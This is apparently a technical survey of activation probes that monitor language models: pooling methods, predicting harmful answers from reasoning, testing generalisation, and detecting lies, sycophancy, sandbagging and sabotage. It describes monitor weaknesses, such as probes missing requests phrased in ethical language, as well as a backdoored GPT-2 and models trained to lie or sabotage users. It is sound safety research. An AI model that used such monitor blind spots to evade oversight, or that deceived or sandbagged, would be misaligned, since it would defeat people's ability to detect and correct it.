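Average pooling can make a probe's training data depend on text length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studies probes trained on pairs of texts that differ only at the end. Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so the activations before the difference are identical. Subtracting the two averages therefore gives the last-token difference divided by the length of the text, which gives short examples more weight. On a set of true and false statements, a mean-difference probe classified 66% as true with this effect and 55% after it was removed.

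No single pooling rule has worked best in every experiment. Boppana and colleagues predicted DeepSeek-R1's final multiple-choice answer with 88% accuracy using attention pooling and 32% using single tokens, where guessing gives 25%. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did worse than a plain average, especially on long replies. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, average and attention pooling on one model and found that the best choice varied with the behaviour and the data. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 rules, including some that average only the tokens in names of people and places and others that weight each token by the attention it receives inside the model.

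Whatever the rule, the builder should use it in both training and testing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes at the last token, then applied them to every token and took the maximum score. Accuracy fell in every case. This shows that a last-token probe does not work well on other tokens, but a probe fitted to all the tokens might have done better.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) pools over a smaller unit, the reasoning step, by taking either the coordinate-wise maximum of the step's token activations or the activation of its last token. This gives the monitor one reading per step, so it can follow the reasoning without one early sentence dominating the rest.

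### Combining layers

Builders can avoid choosing a single layer by training a probe on each of several layers and learning how to weight their scores. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, does this with

p(t) = σ(α₁s₁(t) + … + α_L s_L(t) + c),

where s_l(t) is the score from layer l, the weights α and the constant c come from training, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in logistic regression. The combined probe matched or slightly beat the best single-layer probes. Its main advantage is that nobody has to search for the best layer for each new property. That search can matter: among 32 single-layer probes with pooling, AUROC rose from 0.64 at the first layer to 0.95 at layer 13, then fell to 0.91 at the last.

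### Asking a follow-up question

Another way to summarise a long text is to append a question, such as whether the conversation contains violence, and have the probe read the activation at the position where the model is about to reply. Earlier tokens hold information about many things, but at this position the model has to gather the information relevant to the question.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Their tasks were detecting harassment and violence, spotting wrong answers to factual questions and classifying film reviews. Probes with a question did better than probes without one, particularly when training data were scarce or the test data differed in language or format. Reading the last token also worked much better than averaging over the passage, perhaps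 because the question had already led the model to pool information from the passage there. With enough training data, probes could beat the model's own yes-or-no answer by a wide margin. With no training data, asking the model was a reasonable baseline, so anyone who builds a follow-up probe should check that it beats the model's own answer.

This method loses some of the compute savings of probes, because the model has to process extra tokens. Tillman and Mossing compared two layouts. The first puts the name of the property before and after the passage, so the model must reread the whole passage for every property. The second puts the question only at the end, so the model reads the passage once and then a short question for each property. For a 2,000-token conversation, ten properties and 30-token questions, the first layout needs more than 20,000 tokens and the second about 2,300.

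A follow-up question also means that the probe measures the model's state after someone has raised the subject, which may differ from its state while it was reasoning. Researchers have mostly studied follow-up questions as a way to detect lies, and the results depend heavily on the kind of lie.

### Predicting an unsafe answer

Reading a reasoning trace is most useful if it gives a warning before the model answers. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether this is possible on five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had fine-tuned these models on reasoning data without further safety training, and the models often complied with harmful requests. A model might note in its reasoning that a request was illegal and then plan an answer anyway.

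Chan and colleagues took harmful prompts from three benchmarks and cut each chain of thought at the end of every sentence in turn. After each cut, they had the model answer from that point and used the benchmark's own evaluator to label the answer safe or unsafe. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the final token before the cut, reduced to 50 numbers.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers a monitor calls safe that are safe) and recall (the share of safe answers it finds), so a monitor must do well on both to score well. For the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1 on the StrongReject benchmark, the probe's F1 was 0.69. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, scored 0.52, as did a classifier built to recognise harmful content. ModernBERT, a small language model trained for this task, scored 0.44.

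Seven computer science graduate students also took part in a smaller test with 60 examples. The probe, trained on 100 examples, did better than both the students and GPT-4.1 with the same 100 examples in its prompt. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews afterwards showed that these students had picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

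Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike F1, does not depend on a threshold. The probe's advantage is less consistent on this measure. The probe matched the best text classifier for the 14-billion-parameter s1.1 model and for one distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, but for another it scored 0.54 against the classifier's 0.61. The language models they used as text monitors are also far weaker than current ones.

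To test early prediction, Chan and colleagues varied how many sentences the probe received and how far ahead it had to predict. After 30 to 40 sentences, it could predict the safety of an answer 50 sentences later with an F1 of 0.50 to 0.60. With five sentences or fewer, F1 at that distance was only 0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.27 for guessing at the right base rate. Probes trained on complete traces predicted better than probes trained specially for each distance. The model's response may therefore be largely settled early, with later reasoning mostly elaborating on it. Chan and colleagues estimate that reliable prediction takes about half the trace, which is early enough to save some computation but far too late for an immediate warning.

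### Following the score through the reasoning

Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran a broader test on seven reasoning models: a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma-4 models. The probes read the prompt and the chain of thought and predicted whether the WildGuard classifier would judge the final response harmful. The researchers compared three pooling rules and four kinds of training data. Two kinds put examples from existing datasets in a fixed template that introduced the text as possibly harmful and ended with "The above content is". The third used the raw messages, and the fourth used the model's own reasoning, labeled by what the model did next.

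The table gives the mean AUROC over the seven models on WildGuardTest:

| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with prompt and response | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Template with response only | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Raw messages | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| All four | 0.720 | 0.913 | 0.925 |

Probes that read only the last token did worse than those using average or maximum pooling in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The gap was smaller for probes trained on the model's own reasoning, so part of the last-token problem comes from training on templates, whose final token is very different from that of a real trace. The small difference between average and maximum pooling is weak evidence about the pooling methods themselves, because the maximum probes used a small neural network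 and the others used a simpler statistical classifier.

In an earlier version of this experiment, average pooling performed close to chance because of rounding errors. The classifier subtracted two numbers in the thousands to get a difference of about 1, but its low-precision format could only represent numbers of that size in steps of 8 or more. Chrabąszcz and colleagues fixed this by using a more precise format. When a probe performs at chance, researchers should rule out this fault before concluding that the information is missing.

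Template data take much less work to produce than real traces, since the model does not have to generate anything and nobody has to label its behaviour. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models they were nearly as good, with a mean AUROC of 0.954 under maximum pooling, compared with 0.965 for real traces. The gap was much larger for the two Gemma models, where template data scored 0.84 compared with 0.95 for real traces.

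Language models that read the chain of thought did worse than the pooled probes. The best of the three, Qwen3-Next-80B, averaged 0.822. These text monitors had no training examples, had to answer in one word and, unlike the probes, did not see the user's prompt. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the probes' lead comes from activations.

A probe can also produce a reading after every token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the resulting curve a probe trajectory. Without pooling, the predicted probability moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, which was too erratic to be useful. A running average smoothed the curve but responded less and less to new tokens as the trace grew. Using the cumulative maximum kept the curve stable while still letting it rise and fall, so the researchers chose that method.

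They then described each trajectory with features such as its final value, its slope, its largest fall from a peak, how long it stayed above 0.7 and how far it jumped when reasoning began. A second classifier, a random forest, used these features to predict the outcome. For harmful responses, the most informative features described where the trajectory settled. Using 5% of the chain of thought gave a mean AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.944 using all of it. But the features also covered the prompt, and half of these traces were shorter than about 600 tokens, so this result may not hold for much longer reasoning.

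### A probe that failed on new data

The trajectory features were most useful when the original probe did badly on a new dataset. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained template probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless conversations, and tested them on Aegis, a different safety dataset. They compared the probe's final score with two trajectory classifiers, one trained on WildGuardMix and one on Aegis. The probe itself was the same in all three columns:

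| Model | Probe alone | Trajectories, no Aegis training | Trajectories, Aegis training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

On Gemma-4-12B, the probe's AUROC was 0.307, well below chance, so it usually ranked harmful responses below safe ones. The same probe had scored 0.862 on WildGuardTest. It may have been tracking dangerous content instead of the model's behaviour. If Gemma refused the most blatant requests and gave harmful responses to milder ones, such a probe would rank the refusals above the harmful responses.

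The trajectory classifier recovered most of the loss without any examples from Aegis, but the shape of the trajectory may not explain all of the recovery. The template probe learned from the dataset's labels, while the trajectory classifier learned from what the model actually did. On WildGuardTest, trajectories raised Gemma-4-12B's score from 0.862 to 0.976, but a maximum-pooled probe trained on the model's own traces reached 0.963 without using trajectories. Better labels could therefore account for much of the improvement.

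Across 112 combinations of model, training set and test set, adding trajectory features raised AUROC in every case where the original probe scored below 0.70, by an average of 0.217. Where the original probe scored 0.80 or more, the average gain was zero and some results became significantly worse. A developer therefore cannot tell whether trajectory features will help without knowing in advance whether the original probe will fail on new data.

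A probe would be most valuable when a harmful response follows safe-looking reasoning, since a text monitor is likely to miss it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found 508 such cases. At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe alone caught 38.4% of them and the trajectory classifier 42.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both rates are low despite the monitors' high AUROC on the full dataset. Not all of these cases involve a serious mismatch between the reasoning and the response. In one, the reasoning planned harmless ideas for a prank call, but the response included a fake emergency, which WildGuard classified as harmful.

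Predicting mistakes in mathematics was harder. Probes scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on the MATH dataset and between 0.31 and 0.76 on GSM8K. Trajectory features raised scores by an average of 0.063 on unseen problem categories within MATH, but did not help probes on the DeepSeek and Qwen models when they were tested on a different dataset.

### Decoding an answer before it appears in the text

Reasoning Theater shows most clearly that a response can be predictable early. Its probes predicted which of four options the model would choose. Boppana and colleagues trained each attention probe on traces cut off at random points, so that it would work at any stage of the reasoning, and averaged its accuracy over all positions in the trace. The same probe design trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 28%, close to chance, so the successful probe was reading information already in the activations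 rather than having learned to solve the questions itself.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order". As soon as the prompt ended, the probe gave more than 90% probability to the option the model eventually chose. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction barely changed. In another example, about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. Its prediction changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. In this case, the written reasoning seems to have changed the answer.

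Boppana and colleagues checked the probes by cutting off the reasoning and making the model answer immediately. Early in the trace on the easier MMLU questions, these forced answers also matched the model's eventual choice far more often than the text monitor's predictions did. The text monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to give no prediction unless the text leaned clearly towards an option, so its low early accuracy shows that the text had not yet indicated an answer. A text monitor allowed to solve the question might have guessed many of the easy answers correctly.

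The MMLU probes also kept some accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a harder exam. Without further training, they predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers with 68% accuracy and GPT-OSS-120B's with 51%. Training on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's probe remained well calibrated, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right, but GPT-OSS-120B's probe became overconfident.

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" were some evidence of real uncertainty. They appeared about half as often in traces where the probe was confident throughout as in other traces. But individual phrases did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a text monitor could not use them to tell when the answer changed.

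### Models that reason without text

Some experimental models reason without writing text that a monitor could read. A continuous-thought model feeds its activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, repeats this for a few steps and then writes an answer. Probes still work on such a model because its reasoning consists of activations.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and continuous reasoning in models built from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the models to exploit hints and tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer. An attention probe on the answer tokens was the most consistent monitor across both kinds of reasoning. Text monitors could match it on mathematics problems with written reasoning, because an answer taken from a hint often contradicted the calculation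 before it. Detection largely held up on new mathematics problems but got worse on a new set of general questions.

Where the activations are read matters here too. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on stories about moral choices with two artificial triggers. The first trigger was meant to start immoral reasoning, and the second allowed that reasoning to affect the answer. With the first trigger alone, 92% of the model's answers were still moral, compared with 12% when both triggers were present.

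Ramjee trained probes at each of six reasoning positions to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. He then tested them on prompts with the first trigger alone against prompts with none, where the answers were nearly always moral in both groups. The AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first position to 0.651 at the sixth, although at the sixth it was still 0.943 on the kind of prompts used for training. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it as it settles on a moral answer. A simpler explanation is that the probes may have detected the first trigger itself, which was present in every positive example and absent from every negative one in both training and testing, and that its trace faded as the reasoning went on. On either explanation, a monitor that read only the last position would have missed most of the signal.

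## Testing a probe on data unlike its training data

Ordinary held-out examples can fail to reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut, as happened in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, so a developer has to remove the possible shortcuts one at a time and check whether the probe stays accurate.

Suppose a developer wants to detect dangerous requests. The dangerous training examples are elaborate prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and the harmless ones are everyday questions. The dangerous prompts are much longer, so the probe learns to score a prompt by its length and flags anything over 100 tokens. Here is how it does on four small invented test sets:

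| Test set | Dangerous prompts (tokens) | Harmless prompts (tokens) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out examples | 180, 220 | 40, 60 | 1 |
| A topic absent from training | 170, 240 | 30, 70 | 1 |
| Lengths balanced | 40, 200 | 40, 200 | 0.5 |
| Made independently | 15, 25 | 20, 300 | 0.25 |

The probe appears perfect until someone balances the prompt lengths. The last set contains two blunt dangerous questions and a request to summarise a long contract. The probe misses both questions and flags the contract request.

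### The tests in order

The developer should begin by holding out whole groups of examples, such as everything generated from one question, instead of random rows. The dataset from Ivanova and colleagues, for instance, contains 6,456 training examples of reasoning about only 181 anecdotes, or about 36 per anecdote, and the label depends mostly on the anecdote. Under a random split, a probe could succeed by recognising anecdotes it had already seen. Keeping each anecdote entirely in training or entirely in the test set prevents this. A probe can still succeed by using a shortcut present in every group, which is why the length probe passed on a new topic.

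Next, the developer sets the threshold on separate validation data and does not change it afterwards. Ivanova and colleagues try 99 values, keep the best and use it on all later tests. Choosing a new threshold for each test set would use labels that nobody has when the monitor is running. A fixed threshold is often wrong for new data, and the test should reveal that. Tsatsos found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that on an independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. Reporting AUROC as well shows whether the probe's ranking failed or only the threshold did.

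The next step is a text-only baseline, which shows whether the developer needs activations at all. In the invented example, a classifier given only the length matches the probe on the first two test sets. This doesn't prove that the probe uses length, but it shows that the developer can't use those sets to tell a good probe from a useless one. A stricter test deletes the revealing text and scores the probe again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, filtering out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as those in system prompts and reasoning. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also trained model organisms that never put the behaviour into words. On these, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

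The developer then balances any differences between the classes other than the property itself. Length is the usual concern for reasoning models. For a task where a model gives up after repeated failures, Ivanova and colleagues paired each positive example with a negative one taken from the same point in the conversation and ending in a message of similar length. Format also needs balancing, as shown by the probes that mistook rewritten user prompts for evaluations. Topic does too. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tests probes for harmful replies on sets where each prompt appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that responds only to the topic of the prompt scores at chance.

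Balancing removes only the shortcuts that someone thought of. The last test therefore uses data that other people made from different sources and by a different method, because such data are unlikely to share the training set's accidental patterns. Bajwa and Poesio gave these tests priority over ordinary held-out accuracy because early probes for the truth of a statement had failed on inputs as simple as negated sentences.

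### Nine tasks for monitors of reasoning

Ivanova and colleagues built their nine tasks to find methods that reveal more than a reader can learn from the chain of thought. Eight tasks use Qwen3-32B, and the ninth uses Gemma 3 27B, a non-reasoning model that writes at length about its own failures when a user keeps rejecting its answers.

The comparison included three kinds of probe: a linear probe, an attention probe and a probe that reads the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features. It also included a text-only classifier that used TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that are common across texts. The text monitor was GPT-5.2, prompted with or without a few labelled examples. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100.

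For the seven yes-or-no tasks, the main measure is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate (the share of negatives left unflagged). Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, although its balanced accuracy would be 50%. A probe with a decent AUROC can therefore still score close to zero if its threshold is badly placed.

The results below are for data unlike the training data, except in the last task, where the methods needed no training:

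| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will Qwen stop reasoning soon? | Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90; GPT-5.2 scored below chance |
| Will Gemma use a command that it has been told will delete it? | Linear and autoencoder probes scored highest |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence Qwen reports afterwards? | No method did much better than chance, and trained classifiers fell close to zero |
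| Did Qwen agree only because the user stated an opinion? | Probes and GPT-5.2 fell to chance; word counts lost least |
| Did Qwen choose an answer only because a "Stanford professor" favoured it? | The attention probe did best, at 0.67 |
| Is this answer unusual for Qwen on this question? | Most methods barely beat chance |
| Is this chain of thought unusually long or short for this question? | GPT-5.2 did better than most classifiers; the attention probe kept up with it |
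| How undecided is Qwen at this point? | Every method typically did worse than always guessing the average |
| Which earlier sentences can be cut without changing what follows? | No method was particularly good |

Methods other than GPT-5.2 did best on six of the nine tasks, but this doesn't show that activations were the reason. Word counts and attention probes were the only two kinds of classifier that averaged significantly above chance on data unlike their training data, and word counts don't use activations. Both also had more labelled examples to learn from. The training sets Ivanova and colleagues describe contain between 286 and 46,160 examples per task, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful or none. Newer models might also read the traces better than GPT-5.2 did.

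A method can keep most of its score on new data and still perform poorly, if the score was low to begin with. On the task about unusual answers, word counts kept 98% of their original score, but that score was only 0.246.

### A success: predicting when the reasoning will end

Qwen often keeps checking an answer it has already found. On one problem about ice-cream flavours, it checked its answer 13 times without changing it. The task is to predict, from a partial chain of thought, whether the current check is the last one.

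Every test example stops just before Qwen states an answer, so the negatives also look as if they are about to end. This misled GPT-5.2, which predicted an ending for at least 93% of the out-of-distribution examples, when only half were positive. On a balanced set, a monitor that predicts an ending for 93% of examples cannot score above 0.14, even if all its negative predictions are correct. Repeated changes to the prompt did not remove this bias. The trained classifiers, including those based on word counts, did far better, so the text does contain useful evidence that GPT-5.2 failed to use under these prompts.

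The "out-of-distribution" setting here is unusual because it changes the training and validation data and keeps the test set the same. Both settings test on the same 58 partial chains of thought about mathematics and logic puzzles. The in-distribution classifiers learned from puzzles, while the others learned from chemistry, moral dilemmas, reading comprehension and assorted reasoning problems. Autoencoder probes and word counts did better when trained on the unlike data, probably because that data was more varied. This is good evidence that varied training data helps, but weaker evidence that a finished probe would work on new kinds of data. Ivanova and colleagues say they would not choose this design again and plan to rerun the two tasks that use it. The test set has only about 29 examples of each class, so a single error changes the error rate for that class by more than three percentage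 points.

### A failure: detecting sycophancy

In the sycophancy task, Qwen reads an anecdote from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and judges whether the poster did. Ivanova and colleagues ran each anecdote 50 times with a neutral question and 50 times with a user who first gave an opinion. If the opinion raised Qwen's agreement by more than 30 percentage points, and Qwen seldom gave that answer otherwise, they labelled the agreeing runs sycophantic. They took non-sycophantic examples from anecdotes where the opinion made almost no difference. The monitor must classify a single chain of thought as sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

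On new anecdotes, the linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 with a few examples scored 0.83, on a measure adjusted for runs that would have agreed anyway. When the researchers kept the same set-up but asked Qwen whether Reddit comments were sarcastic, both kinds of monitor fell to chance. Their AUROCs fell less, so much of the drop came from thresholds that no longer suited the data.

Even the signal that survives may reflect indecision rather than sycophancy. Ivanova and colleagues interrupted Qwen after each sentence, made it answer, and measured how evenly it spread its probability over the options. Qwen was more undecided throughout the sycophantic runs, because a model that can't decide is easier to sway. In the sarcasm data, this measure alone, with no probe or monitor, separated sycophantic runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.83, about as well as the best methods. But a probe that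 detects indecision would also flag a model that is unsure and has ignored the user.

The conclusions drawn from the testbed changed as it grew. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, an earlier version with five tasks, reported that methods trained on each task did well, while ready-made methods and ordinary text monitors struggled to generalise. The later workshop paper, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, optimised the monitors' prompts and added the interpretability agent and human reviewers. The human reviewers often did no better than chance, and the best method still varied by task. The researchers also combined all the methods into an ensemble, using in-distribution results to make the selection. On data unlike the training data, the ensemble beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. A developer with a new property to monitor therefore has little basis for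 choosing a probe in advance and good reason to test several kinds of monitor.

### When harmful-prompt probes learned the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most negative results on transfer. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined a public collection of malicious prompts with an unrelated collection of ordinary ones. The probes read the last layer's activations at the last token, and their accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections.

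The probes did very poorly on other collections of malicious prompts. The best probe caught 43% of the prompts in AdvBench, and many caught almost none. One probe on Gemma-3-27B missed every prompt in HarmBench, although it had been 99.4% accurate on its own data. Both test sets contain only malicious prompts, and accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold, so a shift in all the scores could explain some of the drop even if the probes still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones. But a shift can't explain all of it, because the same Gemma probe flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in another collection, which means it scored them higher than every malicious prompt in HarmBench.

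Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of the malicious prompts while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so they had evidently relied heavily on phrasing. Individual words also affected the results. On a set of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%.

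A naive Bayes classifier, which just adds up the evidence from individual words or short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections. By itself, this result shows only that the collections were easy to separate, because a probe that detected harm perfectly would have scored about the same. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the probes learn surface patterns, but the reworded prompts are much better evidence of that.

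The fault remained when Wang and colleagues changed the layer or the type of classifier, but this doesn't show that it is inherent to probing, as they conclude. All of these classifiers learned from the same sort of data, in which no harmless prompt was phrased like the malicious ones, so nothing in their training taught them to ignore phrasing. When asked directly whether prompts were malicious, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the information a probe needed was present in those models.

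### Why the high-stakes probes transferred

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic messages and got a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six very different datasets. Five of the six consisted of natural text, and two played no part in choosing the probe design.

McKenzie and colleagues took more care over the training data. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes examples in a range of tones, lengths, languages and styles, so none of these features revealed the label the way a prompt's origin did for Wang and colleagues. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so McKenzie and colleagues had it invent situations first and then write messages about them. They also used a bag-of-words classifier, in effect a text-only baseline, to find and remove examples that words such as "minor" or "trivial" made too easy to classify.

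They also gave the probe more input. Their best designs combined activations from the whole conversation, and their last-token probe consistently performed badly. The amount of input probably matters less than the training data, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects.

The two studies also use different measures. McKenzie and colleagues report AUROC on balanced sets, which ignores errors caused by a poorly placed threshold, while the other study counts those errors in full. They also discarded test examples whose stakes were ambiguous, and they used GPT-4o to label both the training and test data. The probe may therefore have succeeded partly by learning what GPT-4o considers high stakes, although people who checked the labels largely agreed with them.

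The probe still responded to wording. It flagged text about a person who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss requests it should have flagged if they were phrased in ethical language, such as one that advocated "responsible money laundering". There are too few of these handwritten cases to estimate an error rate, but they would help anyone trying to evade the monitor.

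Much of the difference may come from the property being detected. The topic of a conversation often shows whether the situation is high-stakes, and emergencies look much the same in many settings. Other properties take more varied forms, so even carefully made synthetic data can miss some of them.

### Training data written by something else

When a probe fails on new data, a developer can find out why by training a second probe on that data. If the second probe succeeds, the activations contain the information and the original probe used the wrong part of them. If it fails too, better training data won't help that type of probe.

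Checkervarty ran this check on Gemma-3-27B for three properties: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four other language models wrote the training conversations. When these models were given only the definition of the property, an instruction-following probe trained on 590 of their conversations reached a mean AUROC of 0.71. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on examples from the target datasets.

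Off-policy training text can't explain the gap between 0.71 and 0.98, because the target conversations weren't each model's own writing either. Checkervarty used the same conversations for four different probed models. According to Checkervarty's summary, though, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that the method of generating training data matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form.

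The better explanation is that the synthetic data missed some of the kinds of case in the tests. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing for no reason, drifting from the conversation, contradicting a document it was given or embellishing a text it should have left alone. Checkervarty generated a separate batch of examples for each kind of test case, trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others:

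| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on other kinds, synthetic examples | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real examples | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Share of the improvement that remains without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | about 67% |
| Examples needed for half the improvement | 22 | 22 | 164 |

No kind was much harder to learn than the others. When trained on examples of exactly the right kind, probes for all three properties made half their improvement with 7 to 11 synthetic examples. Instruction probes need more data because an example of one kind of failure does little to help them detect the others. In contrast, examples of one kind of high-stakes situation train a probe to detect nearly all the other kinds, which helps explain why McKenzie and colleagues' probe worked on medical notes after training on short invented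 messages.

A developer can run the same check before seeing any real traffic, by listing the kinds of case the monitor should catch, generating examples of each and testing whether a probe trained on one kind recognises the others. If it doesn't, more examples of the kind it was trained on will help little. Once labelled examples of real traffic are available, the developer should add them to the synthetic data rather than replace it. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on both did better than probes trained on deployment examples alone, even when there were 256 deployment examples.

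### Choosing the directions a probe may use

A probe can also fail because it is free to use every direction in the activation. Suppose the first coordinate measures theatrical language and the second measures deception. In a training set of role-play, lies average (3, 1) and honest replies average (0, 0), so the mean-difference method gives the weights (3, 1). If the probe is then applied to business reports, it scores a report containing a lie, at (0, 1), as 1 and an honest but theatrical report, at (2, 0), as 6. A probe restricted to the second coordinate would have scored the lie higher, but nothing in the training data suggested that restriction, since the theatrical coordinate separated those examples even better.

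Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such restrictions in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-play data and tested it on three other datasets. The first contains reports in which a model may hide insider trading, in the second the model is asked directly about the trading, and the third is about sandbagging. The ordinary probe scored 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on them, respectively. They then used principal component analysis to divide the activation into separate directions, ordered by how much the training activations vary along each. A probe trained on the target data using only the first 100 directions scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so those directions contained the relevant information.

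They then built a smaller set of directions by repeatedly adding the one that most improved accuracy on the target data. The weights still came from role-play alone. With 8 to 15 directions, AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. These scores are an upper limit on what selection could achieve, because finding the set requires labelled target data. Neither the directions with the most variation nor those the original probe weighted most heavily worked nearly as well on these two datasets.

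Yoo and Skapars chose directions without target data by showing a language model the training examples at the two extremes of each direction. The model described how the examples differed and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. The 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, 78% of the possible improvement, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, or 25%. The method helped least where the new data differed most from the training data, which is where a developer would most need it.

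Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, get their directions from outside the probe's training data. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor or a cover-up operator, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower or a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The main direction of variation separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They found directions for sycophancy in a similar way, using flatterers and critics.

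Probes limited to the first three directions transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of the ten test datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done worst. Some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, which would be expected if they no longer used shortcuts that worked there. The largest variations were useful here, unlike in Yoo and Skapars's experiment, probably because the characters were chosen to differ in honesty, whereas role-play examples differ in many ways. The evidence is still thin, because the test sets had only 22 to 201 examples, neither study tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and neither tested a reasoning model.

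## Detecting lies, hidden goals and sabotage

In June 2026, a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that probes did poorly on models trained to lie. In October, FAR.AI reported that its probes did well on most of the same models and beat text monitors at catching agents that sabotaged their users' work. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams trained their probes on different data, applied them to different tokens and set their thresholds differently. Both teams were trying to improve on earlier probes, the best known of which is Apollo Research's.

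### Apollo's probe and its threshold

Apollo built its 2025 probe from statements of fact. It removed the last five words of each statement, put an instruction to be honest or dishonest before it, and trained the probe on the model's activations at the last five remaining tokens. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes, Apollo took this set-up almost unchanged from earlier work on honesty, replacing "untruthful" in the instructions with "dishonest".

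The label on each training example therefore records which instruction the model received. Because the end of the statement is missing, the model has often not yet asserted anything, true or false. A probe for lying and a probe for having been told to lie would fit these examples equally well, which is an instance of the aliasing that Jayabahu describes.

Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues at AISI rebuilt the probe and could reach that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's published code. Each reply gets one score, averaged over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all harmless replies and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies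 in Apollo's role-playing test.

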